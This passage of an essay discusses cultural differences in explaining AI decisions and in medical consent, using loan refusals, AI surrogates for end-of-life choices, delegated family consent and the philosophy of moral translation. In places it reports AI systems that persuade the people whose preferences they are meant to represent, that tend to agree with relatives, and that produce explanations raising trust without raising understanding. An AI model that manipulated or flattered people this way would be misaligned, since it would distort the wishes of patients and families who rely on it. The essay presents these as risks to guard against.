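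There is more evidence about tone. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants worked from AI drafts in either a "high-context" style, which leaves more to shared understanding, or a more explicit "low-context" one. Japanese participants kept slightly more of the high-context drafts (a mean reliance score of 0.904, compared with 0.869), while Americans showed no significant difference. The Japanese effect is small and concerns emails people would send, not explanations they would receive. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports on ten countries and finds that a more humanlike style does not raise trust everywhere. Japanese participants reacted badly to it, although some Japanese cultural practices might have suggested the opposite.

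Patients in different countries seem to want some kind of explanation. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, respondents most valued AI advice that could be explained as a doctor would explain it, and the overall pattern resembled an earlier survey's. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* found high expectations of transparency among heart patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Neither result shows which style of explanation patients would understand best.

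Evidence on how long explanations should be is mixed. Peters and Carman cite experiments in which East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed users down and left them less satisfied. A lender can avoid choosing a single length by putting a short version first and the details underneath.

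A larger project announced by WUN (2026), a network of universities, will compare how users in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America respond to a version of ChatGPT that explains its answers.

### One loan refusal in three styles

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 70 points and approves those who end with at least 60. One applicant loses 12 points for missing two payments in the past year and 8 because the instalments would take 45% of the household's income, then gains 5 for being a long-standing customer. The total is 55, so the lender refuses. The applicant would have been approved with a score of 67 without the missed payments, or 63 with affordable instalments.

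The lender drafts three letters:

| Style | Draft | Does it report what drove the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own record | "You missed two payments in the past year." | In part: it omits the instalments |
| Household's circumstances | "Your household has one earner, and the instalments would take 45% of its income." | In part: it omits the missed payments and adds a fact the model did not use |
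| Lender's obligations | "We have a duty to our savers not to make loans that may fail." | No |

An applicant who received the letter about missed payments might spend a year building a clean record, even though the lender would have approved a smaller loan immediately. The letter about the household gives the applicant no reason to check the payment record for errors. The letter about savers would apply to any refusal, so it gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

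Nakao and colleagues designed their loan tool to give explanations that are sound, meaning true to the model, and complete, meaning that they show as much of the information behind the prediction as users can absorb. All three letters are incomplete, and the one about the household is also unsound because of its remark about earners.

The lender could delete that remark and add the same two sentences to every letter: "We refused because of two missed payments and instalments of 45% of household income. If either had been different, we would have approved the loan." The letters would then differ only in style, because an applicant could learn the same facts from any of them and take the same next steps. If two versions lead a careful reader to different next steps, they differ in content. OpenAI has a similar rule that localisation may change the tone of its models' answers but not the substance.

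The lender should still test the wording. The second of those sentences is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have led to a different decision. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that such explanations generally reduced people's understanding in a loan task.

The lender also needs to be careful about what it says caused the missed payments, because the psychological findings would tempt it to tailor that part of the letter. Some readers will take missed payments as a sign of an unreliable person, and others as a sign of a family in trouble, but the model has no information about either. A lender that wrote "you have been careless" to Americans and "your family has had a hard year" to Koreans would be inventing a cause in both letters.

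Sometimes a lender would rather not give the true reason for its decision. Nakao and colleagues trained their model on real loan decisions, and it approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens. If nationality lowered an applicant's score, a sympathetic letter about household finances would hide the fact the applicant most needed for a complaint.

### Explanation as a conversation

Ahmad wants explanations at the end of life to become "an ethical dialogue". In the paper's example, an AI surrogate cites earlier notes in which the patient preferred comfort and wanted to avoid a ventilator. It gives a 90% probability that comfort care matches the patient's wishes, then asks whether the listener wants to review the evidence. Clinicians could also examine which records most influenced the recommendation.

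No hospital uses such a surrogate, so nobody knows how families would respond. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study in which non-experts were unhappy with static explanations and preferred to ask questions in ordinary language. It also warns that user studies of explanations often produce inconsistent results.

The offer to review the evidence is the most useful part of Ahmad's example. A daughter might notice that the notes are three years old, or that a doctor wrote them after a conversation without an interpreter. But her review is useful only if the prediction depended on the notes. A language model could write a plausible paragraph about them even if the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age and diagnosis, and the daughter would then be checking the wrong evidence.

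The 90% can mislead as well. Suppose a hospital tests the surrogate on 1,000 patients who can still speak for themselves. The surrogate gives a figure of 90% for each patient and is right about 900 of them, so the figure looks accurate. But suppose it is right about 855 of the 900 patients with good records and only 45 of the 100 with poor records. The correct figure is then 95% for the first group and 45% for the second. The family of a patient with poor records would hear "90%" about a recommendation that is more likely wrong than right, and changing the tone of the explanation would not help them.

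Relatives also can't tell from the probability alone how the hospital weighed a wrongful do-not-resuscitate order against a missed one. If they weigh the two errors differently from the hospital, they need to know the threshold too.

### Persuasion, accuracy and stereotypes

An explanation that suits its audience may also be more persuasive. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) describes a test that asks readers of Japanese email translations how appropriate each version is and whether they intend to comply with it. Compliance is a reasonable goal for an email asking a colleague for a favour, but a bad one for a surrogate discussing resuscitation. Ahmad warns that an empathetic tone could unintentionally manipulate a family. The risk is greater with a possible future system Ahmad describes, which would talk to relatives in the patient's own style, learned from old messages or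 recordings.

Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of success, even though some of the experts interviewed by Oguine and colleagues saw transparency as a way to build trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by language models increased people's trust and perceived understanding, but people can feel that they understand more when they don't. A better test would include some recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong. Good explanations should make people more likely to reject those recommendations, while merely persuasive ones would make people more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong.

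People may also prefer explanations that serve them less well. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants liked explanations in ordinary language best and decision trees least, but made significantly more consecutive mistakes with the language explanations than with the trees. Participants also did not perform best with the format they personally preferred. But the language explanations were quicker to use than the trees and led to better performance than a third format, maps of the most important features.

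Guessing a user's culture risks stereotyping, a problem Peters and Carman acknowledge with their own categories. *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) found that preferences varied with thinking style, gender, religion, education and political party, all of which differ widely within a country.

Current models also estimate cultural values poorly. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with answers to the World Values Survey, on a scale where higher scores are more individualist. Japan scored 4.07, higher than Germany at 3.38, but the models' advice for Japan averaged 0.43 points below Japan's survey score, which fits an old stereotype of Japan as group-minded. For Nigeria, which scored 1.94, the advice averaged 1.85 points too high.

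### Letting users choose

A lender could let applicants choose among the three corrected letters instead of guessing for them. The letters could have labels such as "my record", "my household" and "the bank's duties", with no mention of nationality. Since every letter would report the same factors, an applicant who chose poorly would lose little. Applicants should also be able to choose a conversation with a member of staff. One participant in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) would "rather hear this from a human", while eight others wanted more statistics.

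Letting applicants choose their style of explanation answers the stereotyping objection well, but it only partly answers the other two. People can choose a style that flatters or misleads them, so the lender has to check the content of every option before offering it. Many applicants will never look at the options, so whoever sets the default will in effect choose for them. To pick the default, the lender could test the letters on a sample of applicants, ask them what they would need to change to get the loan, and use the letter that led to the most correct answers. The lender should also keep applicants' choices out of its credit model, since a preference for one kind of explanation may be a clue to someone's religion or politics.

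Letting people choose their explanation is harder at a hospital bedside, where several relatives may want different explanations of the same recommendation. A son might ask what the family owes his mother, while his sister might ask what their mother said about ventilators. They can still discuss the decision together if the surrogate gives them both the same probability and notes.

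## Who should consent: the person, the family or the community?

A son and daughter may hear the same explanation of a recommendation and still disagree about whether to follow it, so someone needs the authority to decide. In most Western hospitals, that authority belongs first to the patient. Under individual informed consent, a doctor explains a treatment, its risks and the alternatives, checks that the patient has understood, and proceeds only if the patient freely agrees. A patient who is able to decide may refuse even life-saving treatment.

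*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when a key decision is due. Many have left no instructions, so a relative or other surrogate chooses either what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgement) or what would do the patient most good (the best-interest standard). If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily, substituted judgement probably means refusing a blood transfusion, while best interest, as most doctors understand it, means giving one.

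Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order in which surrogates follow the patient's own instructions if there are any, use substituted judgement if there are none, and rely on the patient's best interest when nobody knows what the patient valued.

### Families that decide together

In mainland China, families often decide for patients who could decide for themselves. Li and Iong (2026) report in *Who defines good and bad?* that doctors frequently ask relatives to sign a patient's consent forms, and that families hide bad news to protect the patient. In the Confucian view, a serious illness concerns the whole family. Deciding together has benefits, since relatives share the burden of care and no single child carries the guilt if things go badly.

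But filial piety, the duty to honour and care for one's parents, can also pressure children into insisting on intensive treatment that their parent does not want, because choosing palliative care may look unfilial. The parent may go along with it to spare the children. Li and Iong base their argument on Confucian texts and earlier research, so they cannot say how many patients would rather decide for themselves.

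In a 1995 study, Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles who should decide about life support. Only 28% of the Korean Americans said the patient, compared with 65% of the European Americans. A hospital that left the decision to the family for every Korean American and to the patient for every European American would have gone against the views of 28% of the first group and 35% of the second.

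By August 2025, more than three million people in South Korea had registered advance directives, which are written instructions for future care. Luo, Cho and Cho (2026), in *When advance directives clash with family consent*, explain that Korean doctors must follow a valid registered directive and that relatives decide only if there is none. China has no national law making directives binding, but Shenzhen requires hospitals to respect clear instructions in the medical record. Some people write a directive to spare their children the decision, so writing one need not be a rejection of the family. Chinese scholars also question the family's power. *Improving Chinese patients' autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* argues that relatives should move from an "intervention role" to an "assistance role".

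### Who has the last word in a consultation?

Ahmad describes bedside *shura* (consultation) as including the family, the doctors and the patient's own preference, but the principle alone does not determine who makes the final decision. In Saudi Arabia, a fatwa from the late 1980s gave doctors the final decision about resuscitating a patient whose condition is hopeless. Three competent doctors must agree, and the family's opinion does not bind them. A designer who assumed that Islamic ethics always lets relatives decide would contradict this ruling.

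American relatives don't reliably follow the official Western standard either. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

### How well do relatives know the patient's wishes?

Substituted judgement works only if the surrogate can tell what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked the patients which treatments they would want in situations such as a coma after a stroke, then asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the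 time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

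Even a high rate of correct predictions may be weak evidence that surrogates know the patient. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly, but someone who said "yes" every time would have got 195 right.

### Can an AI surrogate do better?

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on one patient's emails, medical records, past treatment choices and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly they would want it, and how far they would want relatives involved. In April 2026 the team wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that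 it had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes simpler predictors, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models were correct up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. But if 60% of a population wants resuscitation, a system that always answers "yes" would be correct 60% of the time, so the benefit of a predictor can be smaller than its accuracy suggests. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* adds that predictors may fail people whom the training data represent poorly, for example because of migration or culture.

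*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested a more personal system with 15 people in Singapore. In each of five scenarios, participants chose for or against resuscitation, then saw a recommendation from an AI agent that had their stated values and their feedback from the previous round. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and switched after seeing the recommendation. The agent matched the original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. Guessing the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53.

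In those nine cases, participants may have found the agent's reasons convincing or deferred to it because it wrote fluently. Either way, the agent influenced the preferences it was meant to represent. A conscious person can reconsider the next day, but an incapacitated patient cannot correct relatives whom the agent has persuaded.

### Does prediction assume that the individual should decide?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this should settle the matter. A predictor addresses only the factual question. Relatives who regard the decision as theirs might still want to know the answer and weigh it alongside other considerations.

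Prediction therefore does not have to assume individualism, but the choice of what to predict can introduce a moral view. In a BMJ blog post, the builders of one resuscitation tool describe having to ask whether it should predict the instruction on a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted. In a hospital where relatives sign the forms, a tool trained on past files would predict what families decide. The hospital would mislead people if it presented those predictions as the patient's own wishes.

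People who put individual choice first have their own reason to be wary of relying on predicted preferences. Funer and Hempeler argue that a person who makes an advance directive is choosing to authorise others to do something, whereas a predicted preference is only evidence of what the person might choose. Even an accurate prediction doesn't give others that authority, just as a pollster who could predict your vote with 95% accuracy would have no right to cast it for you.

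Surrogates may not want to give up the decision either. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but surrogates wanted to determine how decisions were made. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

### Dynamic consent and the "frozen self"

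A prediction can also be out of date if the system treats a patient's old values as current, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. In the study by Sim and colleagues, nine of the 15 participants revised their stated values or priorities within a single workshop.

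Dynamic consent, which researchers first developed for medical data, treats consent as a continuing process. For an AI surrogate, it could work like this:

1. **Record.** The patient states their wishes and says which data the surrogate may use, such as medical notes but not emails.
2. **Date.** The system stores the date of each entry and who was present.
3. **Review.** The hospital asks again at regular intervals and after major events, such as a new diagnosis or a stay in intensive care.
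4. **Revise.** The patient changes an entry. The system keeps the old version but stops treating it as current.
5. **Withdraw.** The patient cancels permission, and the hospital stops using the data.

Suppose a man writes for years that he wants every possible treatment, then spends two months on a ventilator and says he never wants one again. A model that gave all his words equal weight might predict that he would accept a ventilator, because he had written more before his illness. If his entries are dated, the hospital can give priority to his latest decision.

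The latest record of a patient's wishes isn't always the best guide, since someone may refuse treatment in the week after a spouse's death and feel differently a month later. A later review would catch the change, but reviews stop working when the patient can no longer take part. Someone who lives with dementia for ten years may therefore be treated according to wishes last reviewed years earlier.

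Ahmad would also let surrogates update or withdraw a patient's data, which could allow relatives to rewrite the patient's values. It would be safer to let surrogates add dated notes under their own names but never change the patient's entries. If data is withdrawn, a hospital can delete a model trained on that patient alone, but removing the patient's influence from a shared model may require retraining it.

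### When the data describe a community

One person's withdrawal also does little to protect other people the data describe. A genome reveals facts about relatives, and health records from a small community can bring stigma on all its members even if nobody is named. In 2010, geneticists published the genomes of San men in Namibia who had each agreed to take part. San leaders objected that the researchers had not sought approval from San organisations, and that the paper contained private and insulting material. In 2017, San groups in South Africa issued a research code that requires researchers to respect the community as well as the individual, and to submit their proposals through a process the San control.

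The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply a similar idea to data about Indigenous peoples in general. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should benefit from its data and have a say in who uses it, and users should be able to show how their work supports the community. Ahmad wants Indigenous communities to govern any of their data used in AI surrogates.

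Te Mana Raraunga, a network for Māori control of Māori data, goes further in its 2018 principles. It asks data users to balance individual rights against those of the group, and holds that collective rights will sometimes prevail.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put community control into practice. To build speech recognition for the Māori language, it invited people to record themselves reading aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku refused to sell the recordings to outside companies and licenses them only for projects that benefit Māori, under terms based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship). Each speaker decided whether to record, and the broadcaster set the terms of use on the community's behalf. But the licence could not stop others from using Māori speech they found elsewhere. Te Hiku publicly criticised OpenAI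 for training its Whisper model on more than 1,000 hours of it.

Community consent suits data better than medical treatment. A community can refuse to share recordings without forcing anyone to speak, but if it chose a member's treatment, it would be deciding what happens to that person's body. For data, a project could require permission from both the individual and the community. However, a council could then block a patient who wants to contribute to research on her own disease. Someone must also decide which group represents people who have moved away or belong to several communities.

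### Can a patient choose to let the family decide?

Delegated consent may reconcile the individual and family models of consent to treatment. A patient may want her children to decide, and respecting her choices includes respecting that one. The family's authority then comes from her choice.

Luo and colleagues use this idea in a protocol for Chinese and Korean hospitals. Doctors follow a verified directive if there is one. Otherwise they turn to a representative the patient appointed, and then to the next of kin. The representative ranks above the next of kin because the patient chose that person. Relatives take part in discussions throughout but cannot veto a clear directive.

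Two members of the team tested the protocol by working through 12 scenarios independently. They reached the same result in 10, clarified a rule, and then agreed on all 12. This shows that the rules are consistent, but not that they work on a busy ward. The paper's emergency example also avoids the difficult case, in which the patient and the family disagree. The family refuses a breathing tube, and the doctors then find a directive in which the patient refuses it too.

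A defender of family authority can object that delegation makes the family's authority depend on the patient's permission, which she can withdraw. In the Confucian view, a mother can neither create nor end her son's responsibility for her by signing a form. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* finds that family authority is also conditional in a standard Western approach to medical ethics, under which relatives can lose their role if they depart from the patient's earlier wishes.

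The objection is correct. Delegation is an individualist principle, and a hospital that adopts it should not call it neutral. The best argument for it is that asking a patient who wants her family to decide does her little harm, because she can say so, while failing to ask a patient who wants to decide for herself takes the decision away from her. Delegation requires people to accept that a patient's refusal counts, but not that patients should decide alone.

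Asking can still do some harm, since a patient may not want to hear the diagnosis. The hospital can reduce this risk by asking on admission how much the patient wants to know and whom the doctors should talk to. The patient's answer may depend on how well they think their relatives know their preferences. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know patients' preferences.

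Pressure within families is a more serious problem. A mother may say "my sons will decide" because they are standing beside her bed, or because she depends on their money. The nurse should ask her in private, with an interpreter who isn't a relative, and offer partial delegation, such as "my sons decide, but no more than a week on a ventilator". The mother should also be able to change her mind without her sons knowing. These steps will not remove a sense of duty she has held all her life, but a doctor who kept asking until she chose for herself would also be pressuring her.

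Relatives might also sway the AI if it tends to agree with its users. To guard against this, a hospital should get the surrogate's prediction before relatives tell the system what they want.

### A protocol for one hospital case

Suppose Mrs Chen, who is 79 and has advanced lung disease, arrives at hospital unconscious with pneumonia. A ventilator might give her a few more weeks and a small chance of going home. In 2022 she told her doctor she would refuse one. In 2025, alone with a nurse and an interpreter, she said her three children should decide together, provided nobody kept her on machines for more than four days. An AI surrogate estimates a 75% probability that she would refuse the ventilator. All three children want her kept on it for as long as it takes.

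| Model | Who decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent, using only the 2022 statement | Mrs Chen | No ventilator |
| Substituted judgement, using the AI surrogate | A surrogate who follows the prediction | No ventilator |
| Best interest | A surrogate, with the doctors | Depends on how they weigh a small chance of recovery against her suffering |
| Family authority | Her children | Ventilator, with no time limit |
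| Consultation, if she were Muslim | Depends on the ruling the hospital follows | None until family and doctors have met |
| Delegated consent, using the dated record | Her children, within her limit | Ventilator for up to four days |
| Community consent | Her community | None on treatment, only on the use of community data |

A hospital that accepted delegated consent could proceed as follows:

1. Check whether Mrs Chen can wake enough to answer. If she can understand the choice, ask her.
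2. If she may die before anyone can check her records, stabilise her first. Luo and colleagues then allow emergency staff 30 to 60 minutes to search for a directive.
3. Follow her latest applicable statement, which here is the one from 2025. Where the law recognises only registered directives, the nurse should have helped her to register the change at the time.
4. Use the AI surrogate only for questions that her statements leave open. She has already said who should decide and for how long they may continue treatment, so the 75% prediction cannot override her on either point. The children may still want to hear it, along with a warning that it may reflect what she said in 2022.
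5. Tell the children about the four-day limit and let them decide within it. If they disagree with each other or doubt that she set the limit, call the ethics committee at once.
6. If they choose the ventilator, agree on the day and hour when the trial will end. If she still needs the machine then and has not regained the ability to decide, stop it and keep her comfortable, even if her children would continue.

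## Can the ideas of one moral tradition be translated into another?

A hospital that lets patients make the final decision still has to explain this to their families. Suppose Mrs Lin, who is 74 and fully alert, has cancer, and her surgeon wants to ask whether she would like an operation. Her son asks the surgeon to keep the diagnosis from her and discuss it with him instead. The surgeon answers that the hospital must respect the patient's autonomy. The son, reasoning from family roles, thinks that a mother who has raised her children should not have to carry this burden, and that a son who leaves her to face it has failed her. Moral translation would restate the surgeon's reason so that the son could understand and weigh it, even if he then rejected it.

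### MacIntyre and the second first language

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that some concepts make full sense only within a tradition, because their meaning depends on its beliefs and practices. One of his examples is a pair of names for a city in Northern Ireland. "Doire Columcille" refers to the oak grove of St Columba and is associated with a Catholic community that traces its history back to him, while "Londonderry" is associated with the settlers whom London companies sent there in the seventeenth century. Both names refer to the same place, but replacing one with the other changes what a sentence implies about whose city it is.

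MacIntyre contrasts two ways of knowing a language, as Cooper explains in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (2015). A traveller with a phrasebook matches sentences with sentences, which is enough to get a taxi to a hotel. A fluent speaker can also use a familiar expression in a new way, which MacIntyre calls "knowing how to go on and go further". A phrasebook can't teach this, so MacIntyre thinks that anyone who wants to understand a rival tradition must learn it as a "second first language", much as an anthropologist does by living in another culture.

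Someone with only a basic knowledge of autonomy might think it means that patients make their own medical choices. Someone who understands the concept well also knows that Mrs Lin exercises her autonomy if she tells her son to decide, that her refusal of treatment counts even if it is unwise, and that it may not count if a fever has confused her. Family roles are just as complicated. People who grew up with them know that a good son may argue with his mother, and that obeying her is not always filial.

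MacIntyre thought that a person fluent in two traditions can invent ways to express in one what only the other could express before, so traditions need not stay closed to each other. He thought Thomas Aquinas had done this for the philosophies of Aristotle and Augustine. Many people are in a position to try. Chopra (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant*, quotes a 1985 paper in which MacIntyre describes people who belong fully to two linguistic communities and may have to choose between them. Chopra, a bilingual immigrant, finds that the gap between such worlds seems an inescapable part of life. But the people who feel this gap most strongly understand both sides, so it can't be a complete barrier to understanding.

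Traditions can also be incommensurable, which MacIntyre distinguishes from being untranslatable. Sim (2009), in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*, responds to MacIntyre's claim that Confucian and Aristotelian ethics agree about some virtues but are incommensurable because each has its own standards of interpretation and explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* describes a more radical view, that nobody can meaningfully state one tradition's questions and answers in another's terms. On MacIntyre's view, Mrs Lin's son could understand the surgeon perfectly, yet the two might share no standard for deciding whether her right to choose outranks his duty to protect her.

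MacIntyre still thought that people could have good reasons to change traditions. It can be rational to adopt a rival tradition if it solves a problem that followers of one's own recognise but cannot solve, and explains why they could not solve it. Confucian writers acknowledge, for example, that filial piety can push children to demand medical treatment that their parents do not want. If asking patients directly solves this problem, and the idea of autonomy explains how it arose, a Confucian has a Confucian reason to take autonomy seriously. Defenders of autonomy might likewise have to learn from Confucians about patients who feel abandoned with their choices. Cooper objects that people make each such change by the standards of some tradition, so MacIntyre's account does not guarantee that the changes lead towards the truth.

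### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that people could have concepts entirely closed to outsiders. Suppose explorers meet a people whose sounds they cannot translate at all. To treat the sounds as speech, the explorers must credit the people with complex beliefs and intentions. But they can't know what those beliefs are without translating some of what the people say. If translation failed completely, the explorers would have no evidence that they were hearing a language.

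A relativist could reply that anything that organises or fits experience is a language, whether or not outsiders can translate it. Davidson answers that organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so two languages that organise the world differently must still have many of the same things to arrange. As for fitting experience, he says that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable", but Davidson argues that we cannot understand truth in another language independently of translation.

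Davidson explains partial failures of translation using two similar types of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Either he has misidentified the boat or he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. Davidson concludes that interpreters have to assume other people are right about most things, a principle he calls charity. He also concludes that no evidence can force us to say that people who think differently have different concepts rather than different beliefs.

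Mrs Lin's son might say, "My mother can't decide this." He may wrongly believe that the illness has confused her, or he may use "decide" to mean taking the blame if things go badly, which he thinks no child should ask of a parent. The surgeon needs to find out which he means, because medical test results would address only the first concern.

Davidson's argument gives good reason to reject the idea of a morality that outsiders could never understand at all. It does not show that every moral concept has an equivalent elsewhere. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally, and says we can identify such failures because the translation around them succeeds. The surgeon and the son agree about thousands of ordinary things, such as what a tumour is and that pain is bad. That is enough for them to understand each other, even if they disagree about nearly every moral question in the case.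 Davidson also denies having shown that everyone shares a single scheme. He writes that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being one either.

MacIntyre's argument shows that a concept may lack an equivalent, but outsiders can often understand such a concept through an explanation. English has no word for *li*, but a paragraph about how to mourn parents and greet guests conveys much of its meaning. The philosopher John Haldane made a similar objection, noting that MacIntyre wrote informatively about the cultures he called incommensurable with ours. MacIntyre replied that each language has its own standards of good translation, so a translation that satisfies English speakers may look wrong to speakers of the original language.

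Cooper concludes that Davidson and MacIntyre disagree less than commentators suppose. This seems right, since Davidson mainly argues that translation cannot fail completely, while MacIntyre describes partial failures that a gifted bilingual might repair.

### Three versions of the surgeon's reason

How well a translation works depends on whether adherents of the original tradition recognise it as their view, whether it supports the same inferences, and whether it guides the same actions. The first test follows from MacIntyre's claim in *Whose Justice?* that to understand another tradition is to try to give "the kind of account which an adherent would give" (quoted in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment Blinded Us*).

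The surgeon could translate "respect the patient's autonomy" word for word, since Chinese medical ethicists use the term *zizhu*, roughly "being one's own master", for autonomy. The son would know the word, but he might infer that the hospital wants his mother to cope alone. MacIntyre had warned about moral words that lose their context. According to The New York Review of Books, his earlier book *After Virtue* (1981) argues that people in modern debates use against each other fragments of traditions whose supporting beliefs they have lost.

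A functional equivalent would be "a good son honours his mother's wishes". This appeals to a duty the son already accepts, and if Mrs Lin refuses the operation, it leads to the same result as autonomy. But the two principles lead to different results in other cases. If a 30-year-old patient's father wanted him to have surgery, autonomy would leave the decision to the patient, while a duty to honour one's parents would favour the father. A patient without children would get no protection from the equivalent. Even in Mrs Lin's case, her son could honour what he takes to be her wishes without letting her hear the diagnosis.

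The surgeon could instead explain the difference:

"In this hospital the decision is your mother's, because it is her body. That would still be true if she had no children, or if she were your daughter. It doesn't mean she must face this alone. She can ask you to decide for her, and before we tell her anything we will ask how much she wants to know. You may still believe that a son should carry this for his mother."

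| Version | Do adherents recognise it? | Does it support the same inferences? | Does it guide the same actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | Yes | Not reliably: the son may infer that she must decide alone | Only if he learns what staff mean by it |
| Functional equivalent | In part: staff would accept many of the results, but not the reason | No: it fails for adult children and for patients without children | Often, when an elderly parent has made her wishes known |
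| Explanation of the difference | Yes, if staff have checked it | Most of them | Yes, if he accepts that the hospital may set the rule |

The explanation works best, but it takes longer, and someone who knows both outlooks has to write it. In an emergency, the functional equivalent may be the better choice. The hospital should also test the wording with people who reason from family roles, including sons, daughters and elderly patients, because they may disagree about what those roles require.

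None of the tests asks whether the son is persuaded. He could understand every inference and still think the hospital is wrong.

### Agreement for different reasons

People who can't translate each other's reasons may still agree on what to do. John Rawls called one form of this an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A law against operating on competent patients without their consent could have this kind of support. A liberal might accept it because people have a right to govern themselves, a Christian because God entrusted each person with a body, and a Confucian because forcing a frightened person into surgery is inhumane.

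Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, associates Rawls's idea with a grudging truce between groups who live side by side but have little contact. This is unfair to Rawls, who distinguished an overlapping consensus from such a truce. A truce lasts only as long as the balance of power, whereas people who hold a principle on moral grounds will keep to it even if their own group becomes stronger. Ess also cites a better objection, by Richard Madsen and Tracy Strong, that if we assume all reasonable people share some common ground, we can easily come to despise those who don't share it. Rawls also meant his idea only for the basic political principles of a democratic society, which is a narrower purpose than translation. It might justify a law on consent, but it gives the surgeon little help in talking to the son.

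In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), Charles Taylor suggested that cultures could agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms are right and which legal forms should protect them. One of his examples is a reform movement in Thai Buddhism whose members support democracy and human rights because they are committed to non-violence. Taylor hoped that mutual understanding would grow after the agreement. In a later book, which Ess quotes, he wrote that people can bond "not in spite of but because of difference".

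The surgeon and the son might agree in this way that nobody should lie to a patient who asks a direct question. The surgeon thinks the patient has a right to the information, and the son thinks lies destroy trust between parents and children. Then Mrs Lin asks, "It's nothing serious, is it?" The surgeon hears a direct question, but the son hears a request for reassurance and thinks the trust between him and his mother requires him to give it. The norm they agreed on doesn't settle how to "go on and go further", in MacIntyre's phrase, because that depends on the reasons they left out of the agreement.

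Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes people who agree on the outcome of a particular case, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on the theory behind it. Judges often do this. In the earlier ventilator case, Mrs Chen's children could all accept that doctors should stop after four days because she set that limit. They would not need to decide whether her words bind them because she had a right to choose or because children owe their mother loyalty. Such an agreement is quick to reach, and nobody has to give up a deep belief. However, it offers little guidance about the next patient, who may not have set a limit.

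### One norm with several interpretations

Ess is more ambitious and wants to connect the traditions themselves. Ess's *pros hen* pluralism takes its name from Aristotle's phrase meaning "towards one". Aristotle noticed that we call different things healthy for different but related reasons. An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite because it is a sign of health. In Ess's view, different practices can similarly be interpretations of one shared norm. Germans and Americans, for example, protect privacy mainly as a good for the individual, while people in China and Thailand have protected it mainly as a good for the family or group. This resembles what Oguine and colleagues heard in their interviews about AI.

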